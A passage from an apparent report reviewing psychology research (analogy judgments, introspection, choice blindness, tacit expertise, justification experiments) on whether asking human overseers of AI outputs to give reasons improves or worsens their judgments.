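What makes an analogy sound, according to the theory that Sieck and colleagues used, is its deep structure, meaning the way events are connected, for example by one causing another. Shared characters and objects are surface features. Participants rated each match from 1 ("extremely spurious") to 5 ("extremely sound"), and the researchers estimated how much each kind of similarity counted:

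rating = b₀ + b₁ × (shared objects) + b₂ × (shared deep structure)

Each term in brackets is 1 if the stories share that feature and 0 if they don't. All the pairs shared single actions, so b₀ is the expected rating for a pair that shares nothing else. The expected rating is b₀ + b₁ for a surface match and b₀ + b₂ for a true analogy. The difference, b₂ − b₁, is how much higher people rate a true analogy than a surface match.

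Participants had two minutes to read each pair of stories and then, in most groups, three minutes for a task. Some wrote down the reasons they would base their rating on. Others wrote down what they remembered of the first story, or did a crossword. They then turned the page and rated how well the stories matched, without looking back. Experiment 1 had 72 participants and 12 pairs of stories. Experiment 2 had 128 participants and 8 pairs, with an extra group that rated each pair straight after reading it.

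| Experiment and task before rating | b₀ | b₁ (objects) | b₂ (deep structure) | b₂ − b₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, crossword | 2.64 | 0.46 | 0.97 | 0.51 |
| 1, recalling first story | 3.00 | 0.43 | 0.94 | 0.51 |
| 1, writing reasons | 3.10 | 0.52 | 0.88 | 0.36 |
| 2, no task | 2.51 | 0.45 | 1.25 | 0.80 |
| 2, crossword | 2.62 | 0.23 | 1.35 | 1.12 |
| 2, recalling first story | 2.65 | 0.51 | 1.27 | 0.76 |
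| 2, writing reasons | 2.90 | 0.54 | 1.02 | 0.48 |

In Experiment 1, people who wrote reasons gave higher ratings overall than people who did the crossword. Their b₂ − b₁ was lower, but not significantly. In signal-detection terms, the experiment found a change in response bias but no clear loss of discrimination.

The evidence of a loss was stronger in Experiment 2. People who wrote reasons gave surface matches an average rating of 3.5, compared with 3.0 in the group with no task and 2.8 in the crossword group. Average ratings of true analogies barely differed across the same three groups, at 3.9, 3.8 and 3.9. Literal matches averaged 4.4, so ratings of true analogies had room to rise.

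The published averages and standard errors allow a rough estimate of how often someone choosing between a surface match and a true analogy would rate the surface match higher. If people's average ratings for each kind of pair are normally distributed and independent, this would happen about one time in five for someone in the two control groups and nearly one time in three for someone who wrote reasons. Both figures would be lower if some people rate everything generously.

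The statistical evidence for the loss is modest. In Experiment 2, the weight on deep structure was significantly lower with reasons than in the control groups (p = .03), but only on a one-tailed test, which counts only changes in the predicted direction. A two-tailed test would give about .06. The rise in the weight on objects was not significant. The two control groups also differed from each other by 0.32 in b₂ − b₁, as much as the group with no task differed from the group that wrote reasons. Sieck and colleagues combined both experiments and put the probability that reasons reduce discrimination at about 97%, though they call the effect small. The evidence is stronger for their claim that reasons didn't help, when most people would have expected them to.

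Recalling the first story also raised ratings, clearly in Experiment 1 and less certainly in Experiment 2, but b₂ − b₁ stayed close to its level in the group with no task or, in Experiment 1, the crossword group. So thinking about the stories for longer may be enough to make people rate them more generously, while the loss of discrimination, if real, depends on what people write.

What people wrote partly supports the proposed mechanism. They listed six to eight times as many similarities as differences, which could explain the higher ratings. They compared single actions about five times as often as deep structure. About 80% of their comparisons of deep structure were vague, such as a remark that both stories had the same theme, compared with only 2% to 4% of their comparisons of actions. One of the researchers coded the responses, but a second coder who didn't know the hypotheses agreed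 almost completely about which comparisons were vague.

If the mechanism is right, people who wrote more about deep structure should also have been better at telling true analogies from surface matches. They were only slightly better, and the correlations (0.09 and 0.21) were not significant. One likely reason is that many of their claims were wrong, since between a third and two-fifths of the deep similarities people claimed were in pairs with different plots. An auditor who reads that an AI's argument "hangs together" should be similarly careful, because the phrase is just as easy to write about a bad argument.

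### Tasks on which reasons help

It was reasonable to expect that giving reasons would improve judgments of analogy. Sieck and colleagues cite a 1962 experiment in which people who had to give a reason for each move were better at solving the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs. Students also learn more from worked examples when they explain them to themselves.

In *When does explicit justification impair decision making?*, McMackin and Slovic (2000) objectively measured the quality of people's judgments on two laboratory tasks, one they called intuitive and the other analytic. Thinking explicitly about reasons made judgments worse on the intuitive task and better on the analytic one. This rules out a general claim that reasons are good or bad for judgment, but a comparison of two tasks can't show which of their many differences mattered.

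Hogarth (2002), in *Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition?*, argues that for deliberate analysis to work, a person has to identify the right factors, measure each one and combine them by the right rule. Adding up a grocery bill meets these conditions, because the factors are the prices and the rule is addition. A shopper could also estimate the bill from how full the trolley looks. The estimate would rarely be exactly right but would seldom be far out, whereas misplacing a decimal point when adding the prices can turn a bill of about $100 into one of more than $2,000. Hogarth argues that analysis becomes riskier as a task becomes more complex, because people are more likely to choose the wrong rule or misapply it.

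The same trade-off applies to an overseer's reasons. When an overseer checks a calculation, the reason for rejecting it is usually a step that someone else can check too, so looking for a reason directs attention to the right place. When an overseer judges whether an essay is persuasive, nobody can list all the relevant factors or say how to combine them, and a written reason will cover only some of them.

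But calling a task intuitive doesn't help a developer if the only way to find out is to see whether giving reasons made people worse at it. Newell and Shanks similarly complain that the jam experiment doesn't show which choices need more thought. The analogy research suggests that developers could find out beforehand by checking how well people can describe what matters. Sieck and colleagues cite a 1983 experiment by Gick and Holyoak in which people wrote down how two stories were alike. In 60% of cases, the description left out the analogy. The few people who did mention it were much more likely to use the idea to solve a new problem. If overseers' descriptions of what makes an output good are just as incomplete, the developer can see that asking for reasons may make their judgments worse before anyone has made a bad one.

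### Surface and deep features of AI outputs

The closest counterpart to deep structure in an AI output is how its parts depend on one another. Surface features are those an overseer can notice and name without working out those dependencies.

| Output | Easy to put into words | Harder to put into words |
|---|---|---|
| Research report | Number of sources, length, topics covered | Whether the evidence supports the conclusion |
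| Computer code | Comments, clear names, tidy layout | Whether the parts still work together in unusual cases |
| Story | Setting, vocabulary, vivid details | Pace, and whether the ending follows from what came before |
| Personal advice | Politeness, headings, disclaimers | Whether it deals with the person's real problem |

This sorting is an inference from the story experiments. An important exception is that deep faults can be easy to describe once an overseer has found them. For example, "The report gives two different dates for the same event" is about how two parts fit together, yet it is specific and anyone can check it. It is much harder to say why a report without such faults is good. Requiring justifications may therefore do less harm when overseers look for errors than when they compare two competent answers, which may differ in quality even though neither is plainly wrong about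 anything.

Rules about how to write the reasons could also matter. The guidelines for Nvidia's dataset of AI comparisons forbid vague explanations. If overseers are as vague about deep features as the story readers were, this rule could lead them to replace those features with ones that are easier to describe precisely. It could also make them work out what they mean. Sieck and colleagues suggest that more precise reasons might remove the harm, citing evidence that people solve problems better after receiving a precise, abstract description of how an earlier problem worked. They didn't test whether precision improves judgments.

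The harm from a shift in weights also depends on how often surface features and deeper ones lead to different judgments. In the story experiments, someone who relied on shared characters would still have recognised the literal matches, because those stories shared both characters and plot. If most well-presented AI answers are also sound, overseers who give presentation too much weight will usually still choose correctly. But training a system on their choices may make well-presented wrong answers more common, and these overseers would misjudge them.

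The story experiments may overstate the effect for overseers who go back to the text, because participants couldn't look back at the stories when they wrote their reasons or gave their ratings.

A developer could test this by adapting the design of Sieck and colleagues. The developer would prepare a polished and a plain version of each sound and unsound answer, then ask a random half of the overseers for reasons while everyone could still see the text. The same formula would then give one weight for polish and one for soundness. In Experiment 2, giving reasons reduced discrimination by 0.37 standard deviations compared with the control groups. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size, the developer would need about 115 overseers in each half, whereas Sieck and colleagues had 32 people writing reasons.

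## Whether people know the reasons for their own judgments

The jam and poster experiments showed that giving reasons can change a preference, but they did not show whether the reasons people give are true. That depends on introspective access, the ability to observe what caused one's own judgment instead of inferring it. Psychologists have argued since the 1970s about how much introspective access people have.

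### The argument that people infer their reasons

Nisbett and Wilson (*Telling More Than We Can Know*, 1977) argued that people may have little or no introspective access to how they judge, choose and solve problems. They cited evidence that people often misreport what influenced them, and that these reports closely match the guesses of outsiders who know only the outline of the situation. Outsiders can't look into anyone else's mind, so if their guesses are just as good, people's own reports are probably guesses too. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups rely on common beliefs about what causes what. For example, someone who says they enjoyed a party because they liked the guests may only be repeating why people usually enjoy parties.

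In one experiment, 52 passers-by in a shop judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings, laid out in a row, was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when the interviewers asked whether it might have had an effect, nearly everyone said no.

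Nisbett ran another experiment with Nancy Bellows to compare people's reports with outsiders' guesses. Participants read a long file about a woman applying for a job at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five details: whether the file described her as attractive, called her academic record superb, said she had spilled coffee at the interview, or said she had been in a serious car accident, and whether the participant expected to meet her. Participants rated her on four qualities and said how much each detail had affected each rating. The researchers worked out the actual effects by comparing the ratings of participants who were and weren't given each detail. The outsiders, who read no file, guessed how such details would affect their own ratings.

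| Rating | Correlation of participants' reports with observers' guesses | Correlation of participants' reports with actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

Participants were right about what had affected their ratings of intelligence, but so were the observers, whose guesses correlated at 0.98 with the actual effects. Most people know that a strong academic record makes someone seem intelligent. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed a stricter test of awareness, in which people must describe the causes of their judgments more accurately than an observer could guess them.

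### Objections and a fairer test

Nisbett and Wilson concede that they picked situations partly because they expected people to be wrong about them, although their own predictions were no better than the participants' reports. They also concede that the shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. The job-applicant correlations are imprecise because each compares only five pairs of averages, one for each detail. With so few points, a correlation of 0.14 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.85 to 0.91.

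A deeper objection is to Nisbett and Wilson's distinction between mental contents, which people can observe, and mental processes, which they can't. Suppose a shopper said the last pair of stockings felt smoother, and handling it last really had made it feel smoother. The shopper would have correctly reported a step in their thinking and missed only its cause. Nisbett and Wilson would call the feeling a content and its cause a process. But if every step people can report counts as content, no report could ever be evidence of access to a process, and the claim that people lack such access becomes true by definition.

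A developer often needs only the kind of report that Nisbett and Wilson think people can give, such as what they noticed. If an overseer rejects an answer because two dates seem to clash, it doesn't matter that they can't explain how they noticed the clash. A mistaken reason matters more, as when an overseer prefers an answer because of its position or length but says they chose it for its clarity.

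Wilson later gave up the strongest version of the claim, accepting in his 2002 book *Strangers to Ourselves* that people have special access to the causes of responses that come from conscious thought.

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* that earlier tests of this kind of choice were unfair because they assumed that everyone weighs every attribute of each option, when many people take shortcuts. In their studies, people made 100 choices between pairs of rental homes or pairs of films, with nine attributes listed for each option, such as a home's size or the quality of its kitchen. The researchers used each person's choices to estimate the weight they gave each attribute, allowing for shortcuts, and compared these estimates with what the person reported. The average correlation between estimated and reported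 weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films.

Observers then saw all of another person's choices and earned a bonus for working out the weights. Their correlations averaged about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, well below those of the people who had made the choices (0.80 and 0.57). People therefore did have some awareness of how they chose, by the test that Nisbett and Wilson had proposed. This would have surprised many researchers. When Morris and colleagues asked 147 decision scientists to predict the correlation for homes, the average answer was 0.44.

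The task made introspection easier than it is for most overseers. The screen listed all nine attributes, and the researchers told people at the start to pay attention to how they chose. An overseer comparing two essays has to find the relevant features, and may not notice that length is one of them. Accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. Nothing the researchers measured, including how much insight people thought they had, reliably predicted who would be accurate. A developer therefore can't find the overseers with good insight by asking them how much they have.

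### Thinking aloud and explaining

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argued that the accuracy of a report depends on what people are asked to say. They distinguished three levels:

- **Level 1:** people say words that are already in their mind.
- **Level 2:** people put into words something they are thinking about in another form, such as an image.
- **Level 3:** people pick out certain kinds of thought, or work out something they would not otherwise have attended to, such as their motives.

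Thinking aloud uses the first two levels, while giving reasons usually involves the third. In *Tell Us What You Really Think* (2023), a think-aloud study of a reasoning test, one question was what place a runner is in after overtaking the person in second. Someone thinking aloud might say, "First. No, second." Someone explaining the answer might say that a runner who overtakes another takes that person's place. This is a good explanation, but the person may not have thought of it until they had to give one.

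According to Ericsson and Simon, people in Nisbett and Wilson's examples gave inaccurate reports because the questions were about things they had never attended to. A shopper who had never thought about the position of the stockings had no memory of it to report, so had to infer a reason.

The two sides also read an older experiment differently. In 1931 the psychologist Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. The hardest solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people got stuck, Maier casually set a cord moving, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third later mentioned this hint. Ericsson and Simon point out that everyone who described reaching the solution in several steps did mention it. Those who didn't mention it said the idea had come all at once, so they may have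 had no intermediate thought to remember. But this does not explain another of Maier's findings that Nisbett and Wilson stress. Some people saw a useless hint before the real one, and all of them credited the useless hint and denied the real one had helped.

This disagreement has limited importance for a developer, because overseers who must justify their judgments have to give the kind of report that both sides distrust. They can remember and report a reason they had in mind while judging, but if they had none in mind, they have to infer one.

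Thinking aloud and explaining also have different effects on performance. Double and Birney (2019) report in *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition* that a 2011 meta-analysis of 94 studies by Fox, Ericsson and Best found that people did no better or worse when they only voiced their thoughts, but did better when they had to explain them. There are exceptions, such as a study in which thinking aloud raised older adults' scores on a reasoning test by an average of 11 IQ points but didn't affect younger adults' scores or performance on three other tasks.

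McMackin and Slovic found that explaining doesn't help on every task. Where it does help, the benefit is a reason to be cautious about the explanations. If having to explain changes how people think, their explanations can at best describe the changed thinking, not how they would have judged if nobody had asked.

A developer who wants to learn how overseers normally judge could therefore ask some of them to think aloud while they read. Their comments would still leave out any influence they don't notice. Ericsson and Simon also found that people tend to fall silent or leave things out when a task gets demanding, so the recordings might be least informative for the hardest judgments.

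### Defending a choice one didn't make

Some researchers have tested people's stated reasons by secretly switching their choices. In *Magic at the marketplace*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010) set up a tasting stand in a Swedish supermarket, where 180 customers compared two jams and two teas. After customers chose a favourite from each pair, the researchers asked them to try it again and explain their preference. For either the jam or the tea, however, the researchers served the one the customer had rejected. The jars had a lid at both ends and a different product in each half, so an experimenter could make the switch by turning a jar over.

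Customers objected at once in only about 14% of the switched trials. The total rose to only 33.3% for jam and 32.2% for tea when the researchers included customers who said afterwards that they had noticed, and those who only remarked that the sample tasted or smelled different the second time. Customers missed at least half of the switches between cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit jam. Offering customers their chosen product to take home made no difference to the detection rate for jam, and for tea the rate was lower with the gift (19.6%) than without it (46.3%).

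The researchers call this failure choice blindness, and first reported it in 2005 in an experiment where people chose the more attractive of two faces. It also occurs with opinions. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, describes a 2012 experiment in which Hall, Johansson and Strandberg secretly altered people's answers to a survey on moral questions. People noticed between a third and a half of the changes at the time, and some defended the opposite of the view they had given. In later research, reversing people's political answers in the same way shifted how they intended to vote, so a mistaken belief about one's own choice can affect later choices.

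Wu adapted the method to feedback on AI. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of AI answers. After some choices, they saw a page headed "You selected this response as the better one" and explained their choice. Four times per person, the page instead showed the answer they had rejected. They objected in only 9% of these 200 trials. One participant chose a sensible explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. When the page showed an answer claiming that Lucifer is a planet, the participant praised it as "specific and accurate". When people did not object, their reasons were indistinguishable in length and timing from those they gave for their real choices.

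These figures may exaggerate how often people fail to notice a switch. Wu counted a switch as detected only if the participant explicitly said that this was not the answer they had chosen. Some people never objected but gave reasons that fitted their original choice, and nine people who raised no objection described the switches in a questionnaire afterwards. Wu also cites pupil measurements by Grassi and colleagues (2025), which suggest that some people register a switch without reporting it. Marchant and colleagues (2025) found that signs that the experimenter is incompetent influence the effect. People may hold back an objection because they trust the researchers more than their own memory, or because they don't want to make a fuss.

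Even people who notice nothing may not be making up a false account of why they chose. A customer who has just tasted a jam and is asked why they like it may truthfully describe what is good about that jam. They have forgotten or misidentified their choice, but this failure of memory doesn't prove that they were unaware of their reasons when they chose. Many of Wu's participants may also have had only weak preferences to remember. Their choices matched the dataset's existing labels just 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

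Wu argues that it doesn't matter to a developer whether people fail to notice a switch or notice it and stay silent, because the training data would be equally corrupted. This is true only if something has already changed the recorded choice. In the experiment, the researcher switched the answers, so the 91% of switches that passed without objection don't mean 91% of ordinary labels are wrong. But the result casts doubt on using rationales to catch mistakes. If an overseer clicks the wrong answer and the next page presents it as their choice, they may write a convincing defence of it.

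### Overrating how well one can justify a view

People can also be wrong about how good their reasons are. Fisher and Keil (2014), in *The Illusion of Argument Justification*, asked people online to rate how well they could justify their positions on 20 controversial topics, such as capital punishment. Participants spent about six seconds on each topic. They then wrote the best argument they could on four of the topics and rated themselves again. Among the 95 who had passed a test of their ability to judge arguments, the average rating fell from 4.40 to 3.72 on a seven-point scale.

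Writing an argument made people's self-ratings more realistic, but they were still too high. Independent readers gave 36 of the arguments an average rating of 3.31, while the writers had given the same arguments 4.03. People who cared more about the topics rated themselves higher, but the readers did not rate their arguments significantly higher.

Fisher and Keil argue that attempting something does not always make people feel less sure of themselves, since earlier research often found no such drop when people had to recall facts, describe procedures or tell a story. They also had people argue for the opposing view first. This removed the link between caring about a topic and overrating oneself, but self-ratings still fell from 4.20 to 3.47 after people argued for their own side.

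An overseer may therefore feel sure they can defend a judgment until they have to. Asking for reasons can show them that they have few, which is useful if the judgment rested only on a first impression. But a weak defence doesn't make a position wrong. The independent readers rated how well people argued about capital punishment, not whether they were right.

### Checking the judgment and the rationale separately

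A sound judgment can come with a false rationale, so an auditor who rejects every judgment with a poor rationale will lose some good ones. The same auditor might accept the praise for the answer about Lucifer because it is specific and clearly written. To check whether a judgment is right, the auditor has to compare it with something other than its rationale.

Checking whether rationales are true takes a different test. One option is to vary a feature, such as an answer's length or position, and see whether it affects overseers' choices more than they report. Another is to compare overseers' reasons with those given by people who didn't make the judgments, as Nisbett and Wilson did with their observers. In the OpenAI benchmark described earlier, experts' justifications suggested that most of the models lost mainly because they failed to follow instructions. The developers could ask other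 professionals, who hadn't seen the work, why they would expect an AI model to lose. If they gave the same answer, it could still be correct, as the observers were about what affects ratings of intelligence. But the developers would need other evidence, such as a count of the instructions each model missed, before relying on it.

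## When experts know more than they can say

People can judge well without knowing how they do it. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". His example was a familiar face, which we can pick out of a crowd without being able to say how we recognise it. Tacit expertise is skill of this kind, which someone can use reliably but can't fully put into words. An overseer who has it may be right about an AI system's output and still be unable to give a good explanation when a form requires one.

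*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes how some nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive. When researchers asked how they knew, the nurses at first couldn't explain. The researchers then questioned them closely about particular incidents and identified a range of signs, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical or nursing literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. A second study confirmed the findings with nurses at another hospital and led to a course that taught new nurses the signs.

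If the unit had required a written reason for every alarm, the nurses might have kept quiet or relied on misleading textbook signs. They could eventually put their knowledge into words, but that took trained interviewers asking detailed questions about real cases, which is far more help than an overseer gets from a comment box.

### When to trust an expert's intuition

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing that intuitive judgments go wrong, while Gary Klein studied people who make them well, such as fire commanders. They expected to disagree about expert intuition but found that they mostly agreed. Both accepted Herbert Simon's view that intuition is recognition, in which something in the situation calls up a memory that provides the answer.

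"Conditions for Intuitive Expertise" (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) concludes that an expert's intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The situation must contain cues that reliably predict the outcome, and the expert must have had enough practice, with good feedback, to learn them. Nurses on a neonatal ward meet both conditions, because sick babies show early signs and the nurses soon find out which babies were ill. Stock traders lack reliable cues, because a share's price already reflects any public information that would predict how it will change.

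Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed that certain patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease. His predictions kept coming true, so he had no reason to doubt them.

A person can meet the conditions for one task but not for another. In a 1992 review, the psychologist James Shanteau listed chess masters, mathematicians and livestock judges among the professionals with real expertise, and court judges, clinical psychologists and intelligence analysts among those who performed poorly. Auditors appeared on both lists. They may be good at judging routine accounts but much worse at spotting signs of fraud.

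An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether a judgment is right. When Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, he felt certain he could tell how each would turn out, even though results from the training school showed that the assessments predicted almost nothing. Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trusting an expert's intuition don't include being able to explain it. If they are right, a developer deciding which overseers to believe should look at how regular the task is and how much feedback the overseers have had on it before considering how well they write.

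### Weighing features and comparing cases

Psychologists distinguish two ways of judging something that has several features. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017), in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*, use the example of a teacher grading essays. Rule-based judgment is the weighted sum described earlier, in which coherent reasoning might count for more than formatting. In case-based judgment, the teacher compares the essay with essays whose grades they remember, and the most similar ones count most. A common way to write this is

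judgment = (s₁y₁ + s₂y₂ + …) / (s₁ + s₂ + …)

where each y is the grade of a remembered essay and each s is how similar it is to the new one. Suppose the teacher remembers essays that got 80, 60 and 50, and the new essay's similarity to them is 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The formula gives a grade of 73. The teacher doesn't need to know what made the best essay good, only that the new one resembles it.

Weighing features works well when each one adds the same amount regardless of the others, but comparing cases tends to work better when features interact. For example, citations strengthen a report only if the cited sources support what it claims, so no fixed number of points per citation would be right.

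People who judge by weighing features should find it easy to give reasons, because they can list the features and say how much each one counted. People who judge by comparing cases have less to report. "It reminds me of a report that turned out to be wrong" may describe their thinking accurately, but it would meet few guidelines. If they expect to have to justify their judgments, they may switch to a rule they can state. Earlier experiments suggested that giving reasons changes how much each feature counts. Here, people would change their method of judging, which should make them less accurate where features interact.

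### Paying attention to one's own judging

In *Choking Under Pressure*, DeCaro, Thomas and colleagues (2011) tested whether attending to one's own thinking disrupts this sort of learning. In their first experiment, 103 students learned to sort 16 patterns of coloured shapes into two categories. After each attempt, they saw whether they were right, and they finished when they got eight in a row. Some categories depended on one feature, such as whether a symbol was red or green. In others, three features each counted towards one category or the other, and the pattern belonged to whichever category had more. The researchers expected people to learn these harder categories by gradually getting used to which patterns belonged where, without working out the rule.

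Everyone first learned one category of each type with no other task. Then 57 of the students learned two more, but before each answer they stopped to think about how they would decide and to rate their confidence. They needed more attempts than before to learn the harder categories, but not the easier ones, and they relied more on rules about one or two features. A one-feature rule gets 75% of the harder patterns right, which feels like progress, but someone using it has only about a 10% chance of getting any particular eight in a row right.

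In a second experiment, 40 students learned while the experimenter filmed them and told them that students and professors would watch the recording. Again, they became slower at learning the harder categories but not the easier ones. This result is uncertain because it compares the students with their own earlier performance. A control group that nobody filmed also slowed very slightly, and the gap between the two groups, based on the published figures, was about 1.4 standard errors, which could easily be due to chance.

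Nobody in these experiments had to give reasons. The experiments are still relevant to overseers, partly because many feedback forms ask for a confidence rating, and asking for one was enough to slow learning in the first experiment. But the harder categories did follow a simple rule, which was to go with the majority of three features. Students may have hurt their learning by adopting a poor rule too early, rather than because there was no usable rule to state. They were also learning something new, so the results don't show that self-observation would harm a skill an expert already has.

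De Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011) tested something closer to a justification requirement. Their experiments, as Hoffmann and colleagues report, compared process accountability, where people expect to explain how they reached a judgment, with outcome accountability, where people expect others to assess whether it was right. Across three experiments, people who expected to explain themselves were more accurate when the features simply added up to the right answer. Among people who scored low on a scale of rational thinking, those who expected to explain themselves also applied their rule more consistently. The two accountability groups did equally well on a task where the features had a curved relationship to the right answer.

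So explaining helped people weigh features and did no visible harm in the curved task, where weighing features works badly. But it isn't clear whether people in that task compared cases or just used an unsuitable rule. The difference between the two kinds of accountability is also hard to interpret, because expecting to explain may have made people better, or expecting others to judge their results may have made them worse.

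### A direct test of justification

Hoffmann and colleagues compared people who had to justify their judgments with people who had no accountability instructions at all. In Experiment 1, 144 people in Berlin learned to estimate how poisonous imaginary bugs were, on a scale from 0 to 50, from the length of their legs, antennae and wings and the number of spots on their backs. If x₁ to x₄ stand for these four features in random order, each scored from 0 to 5, then

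toxicity = (4x₁ + 3x₂ + 2x₃ + x₄ + 2x₁x₂x₃ + x₂x₃x₄) / 8.5

The formula multiplies features together, so a feature's effect depends on the others. For a bug with x₃ at 4 and x₄ at 0, raising x₁ from 0 to 5 adds about 26 points if x₂ is 5, but only about 2 if x₂ is 0. No fixed weight for x₁ could capture that, so remembering similar bugs should work better.

Participants judged 25 bugs ten times each, in ten rounds of 25 trials, and saw the correct answer after every trial. On two unpredictable trials in each round, 20 in total, two of the three groups had an extra task after giving their estimate. One group had to explain the estimate well enough for another person to arrive at the same number without being told it. The better someone else could reproduce their estimates, the higher their chance of winning a €50 voucher. The second group had to divide each estimate into the amounts that the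 four features had contributed. The third, a control group, had no extra task. Finally, everyone judged 15 new bugs four times each, with no feedback and no explanations.

In Experiment 2, 110 people in Basel did the same task with an additive formula, 4x₁ + 3x₂ + 2x₃ + x₄, which suits people who weigh features. If having to justify judgments encourages people to weigh features, it should have made them more accurate. The table shows each group's average error. The last column gives the share of people whose judgments best fitted a mathematical model of comparing cases.

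| Group | Error, first training round | Error, last training round | Error, new bugs | Compared cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, justified estimates | 10.4 | 5.5 | 6.2 | 49% |
| 1, divided up estimates | 9.4 | 5.2 | 5.7 | 64% |
| 1, control | 9.5 | 5.1 | 5.5 | 56% |
| 2, justified estimates | 9.8 | 5.3 | 6.2 | 18% |
| 2, control | 8.9 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 11% |

Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that justification made no difference to accuracy in either experiment. They used Bayes factors, which measure how many times more likely the results are if there is an effect than if there isn't. For errors on new bugs in Experiment 1, the Bayes factor was 0.18, so the results were between five and six times more likely if there was no effect. In Experiment 2, the results on new bugs were about eleven times more likely if justification brought no improvement than if it did. The evidence on whether justification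 had any effect during training was inconclusive.

The experiments rule out a large harm better than a small one. In both experiments, people who had to justify their estimates did slightly worse on new bugs. Combining the published averages gives a gap of about a quarter of a standard deviation, with a 95% interval from just below zero to about half a standard deviation. This gap could easily be luck, because the groups that had to justify their estimates were already about 0.9 points behind in the first round of training, when they had written only two justifications, and they had made up more than half of that by the last round.

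Accuracy alone also couldn't show whether people had changed their method. In the control group of Experiment 1, the average error on new bugs was 5.0 for people who compared cases and 6.2 for people who weighed features. Even if justification had made everyone weigh features, the group's error would have risen only from 5.5 to about 6.2, which is what the justification group scored. The last column of the table shows that about half of the people who had to justify their estimates still compared cases, so there was no wholesale switch. With fewer than 50 people in each group, a modest switch could have gone unnoticed.

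Justifying an estimate did make participants less confident in it. They said how far off they thought each estimate was, and they expected a larger error when they had just justified one, by about a fifth to a quarter of a standard deviation. The effect was gone by the next trial. People who only divided up their estimates didn't become less confident. Struggling to explain a judgment may therefore make people doubt it without making it any worse.

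The justifications also didn't help distinguish good judges from bad ones. People's accuracy at the end of training was unrelated to how often they gave reasons or how much information they included. Most justifications mentioned superficial characteristics.

These results don't show how an experienced overseer would be affected. Everyone in the experiments was new to the task, so nobody had years of tacit expertise to lose. People explained only 8% of their estimates, but they didn't know in advance which ones, which should have kept them ready to explain any of them. They also learned the correct answer every time, which overseers rarely do, so they would soon have noticed if a rule they had adopted because they could explain it was making them less accurate.

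Finally, people justified each estimate only after making it, so a justification could affect only later estimates. The experiments tested whether having to explain some judgments worsens a person's judgment in general. They can't show whether having to write down reasons before deciding changes the decision.

### Experts and the half-trained

Having to justify a judgment may do less harm to full experts than to people with partial expertise. In *Learning to Decide with and without Reasoning*, Leisti and Häkkinen (2017) describe a model by Dijkstra and colleagues that distinguishes what people have learned through experience from what they can put into words. In this model, people with a lot of experience who can also put what they know into words can explain their judgments without making them worse, and complete beginners have no skill to disrupt. The people at risk are those who have learned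 from experience but can't explain what they know. People who can explain the theory but lack experience, such as newly qualified doctors who have seen few patients, should benefit from having to reason explicitly.

The model fits the wine tasters described earlier, since describing a wine impaired only the regular drinkers who had little training. It also fits a golf experiment by Flegal and Anderson (2008), in which intermediate golfers putted worse after describing their putting in detail, but less skilled golfers did not. The experiment included no top players, so it can't show whether full expertise protects against this effect.

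Research on sport suggests that experts may perform worse when they attend to the details of what they are doing. DeCaro and colleagues cite a study in which expert baseball players in a batting simulator made more errors under pressure and became better at reporting which way their bat was moving. They seem to have been paying more attention to the parts of the swing at the expense of the whole. This may not apply to overseers, who can stop, reread and change their mind, while a batter has to act within a fraction of a second. Movement may also be a special case, because a player who can describe a perfect swing may not be able to make one.

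By this model, a job title doesn't show who is at risk. The neonatal nurses were experts, but before the interviews they lacked the words to describe what they had learned from experience. A programmer who has reviewed thousands of changes but never taught anyone how to review could be in the same position.

Explaining may also help people move out of this group. Leisti and Häkkinen had students choose between versions of a photograph that differed in blur, noise, colour or brightness. Explaining their choices didn't help when the task was completely new, but over time it made their preferences more stable. A stable preference can still be wrong, and small defects in photographs are easy to name. Even so, a developer who tests a justification requirement only on an overseer's first day could miss a later benefit.

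### Simple rules that beat experts

Simple rules often produce better judgments than experts do, which is a strong argument for making experts state their rules. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared human forecasts, mostly by clinical psychologists, with those of simple statistical formulas. The outcomes ranged from academic success to violence. The formulas used only part of the information the clinicians had, yet were more accurate in almost every case.

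In 1970 Lewis Goldberg showed that a formula could even be more accurate than the person it imitated. In his study, which Kahneman and Klein describe, 29 clinicians used personality test results to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg worked out how much weight each clinician gave to the test's 11 scales, then used formulas with those weights to predict new cases. The formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians.

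Kahneman and Klein think the only plausible explanation is that people are inconsistent. They often reach different conclusions when they see the same case twice, and a formula doesn't. If a person's departures from their own rule are random, then

accuracy of the person = accuracy of their rule × how consistently they follow it

where each quantity is a correlation between 0 and 1. Someone whose rule correlates at 0.5 with the truth, and whose judgments correlate at 0.8 with that rule, will reach an accuracy of only 0.4.

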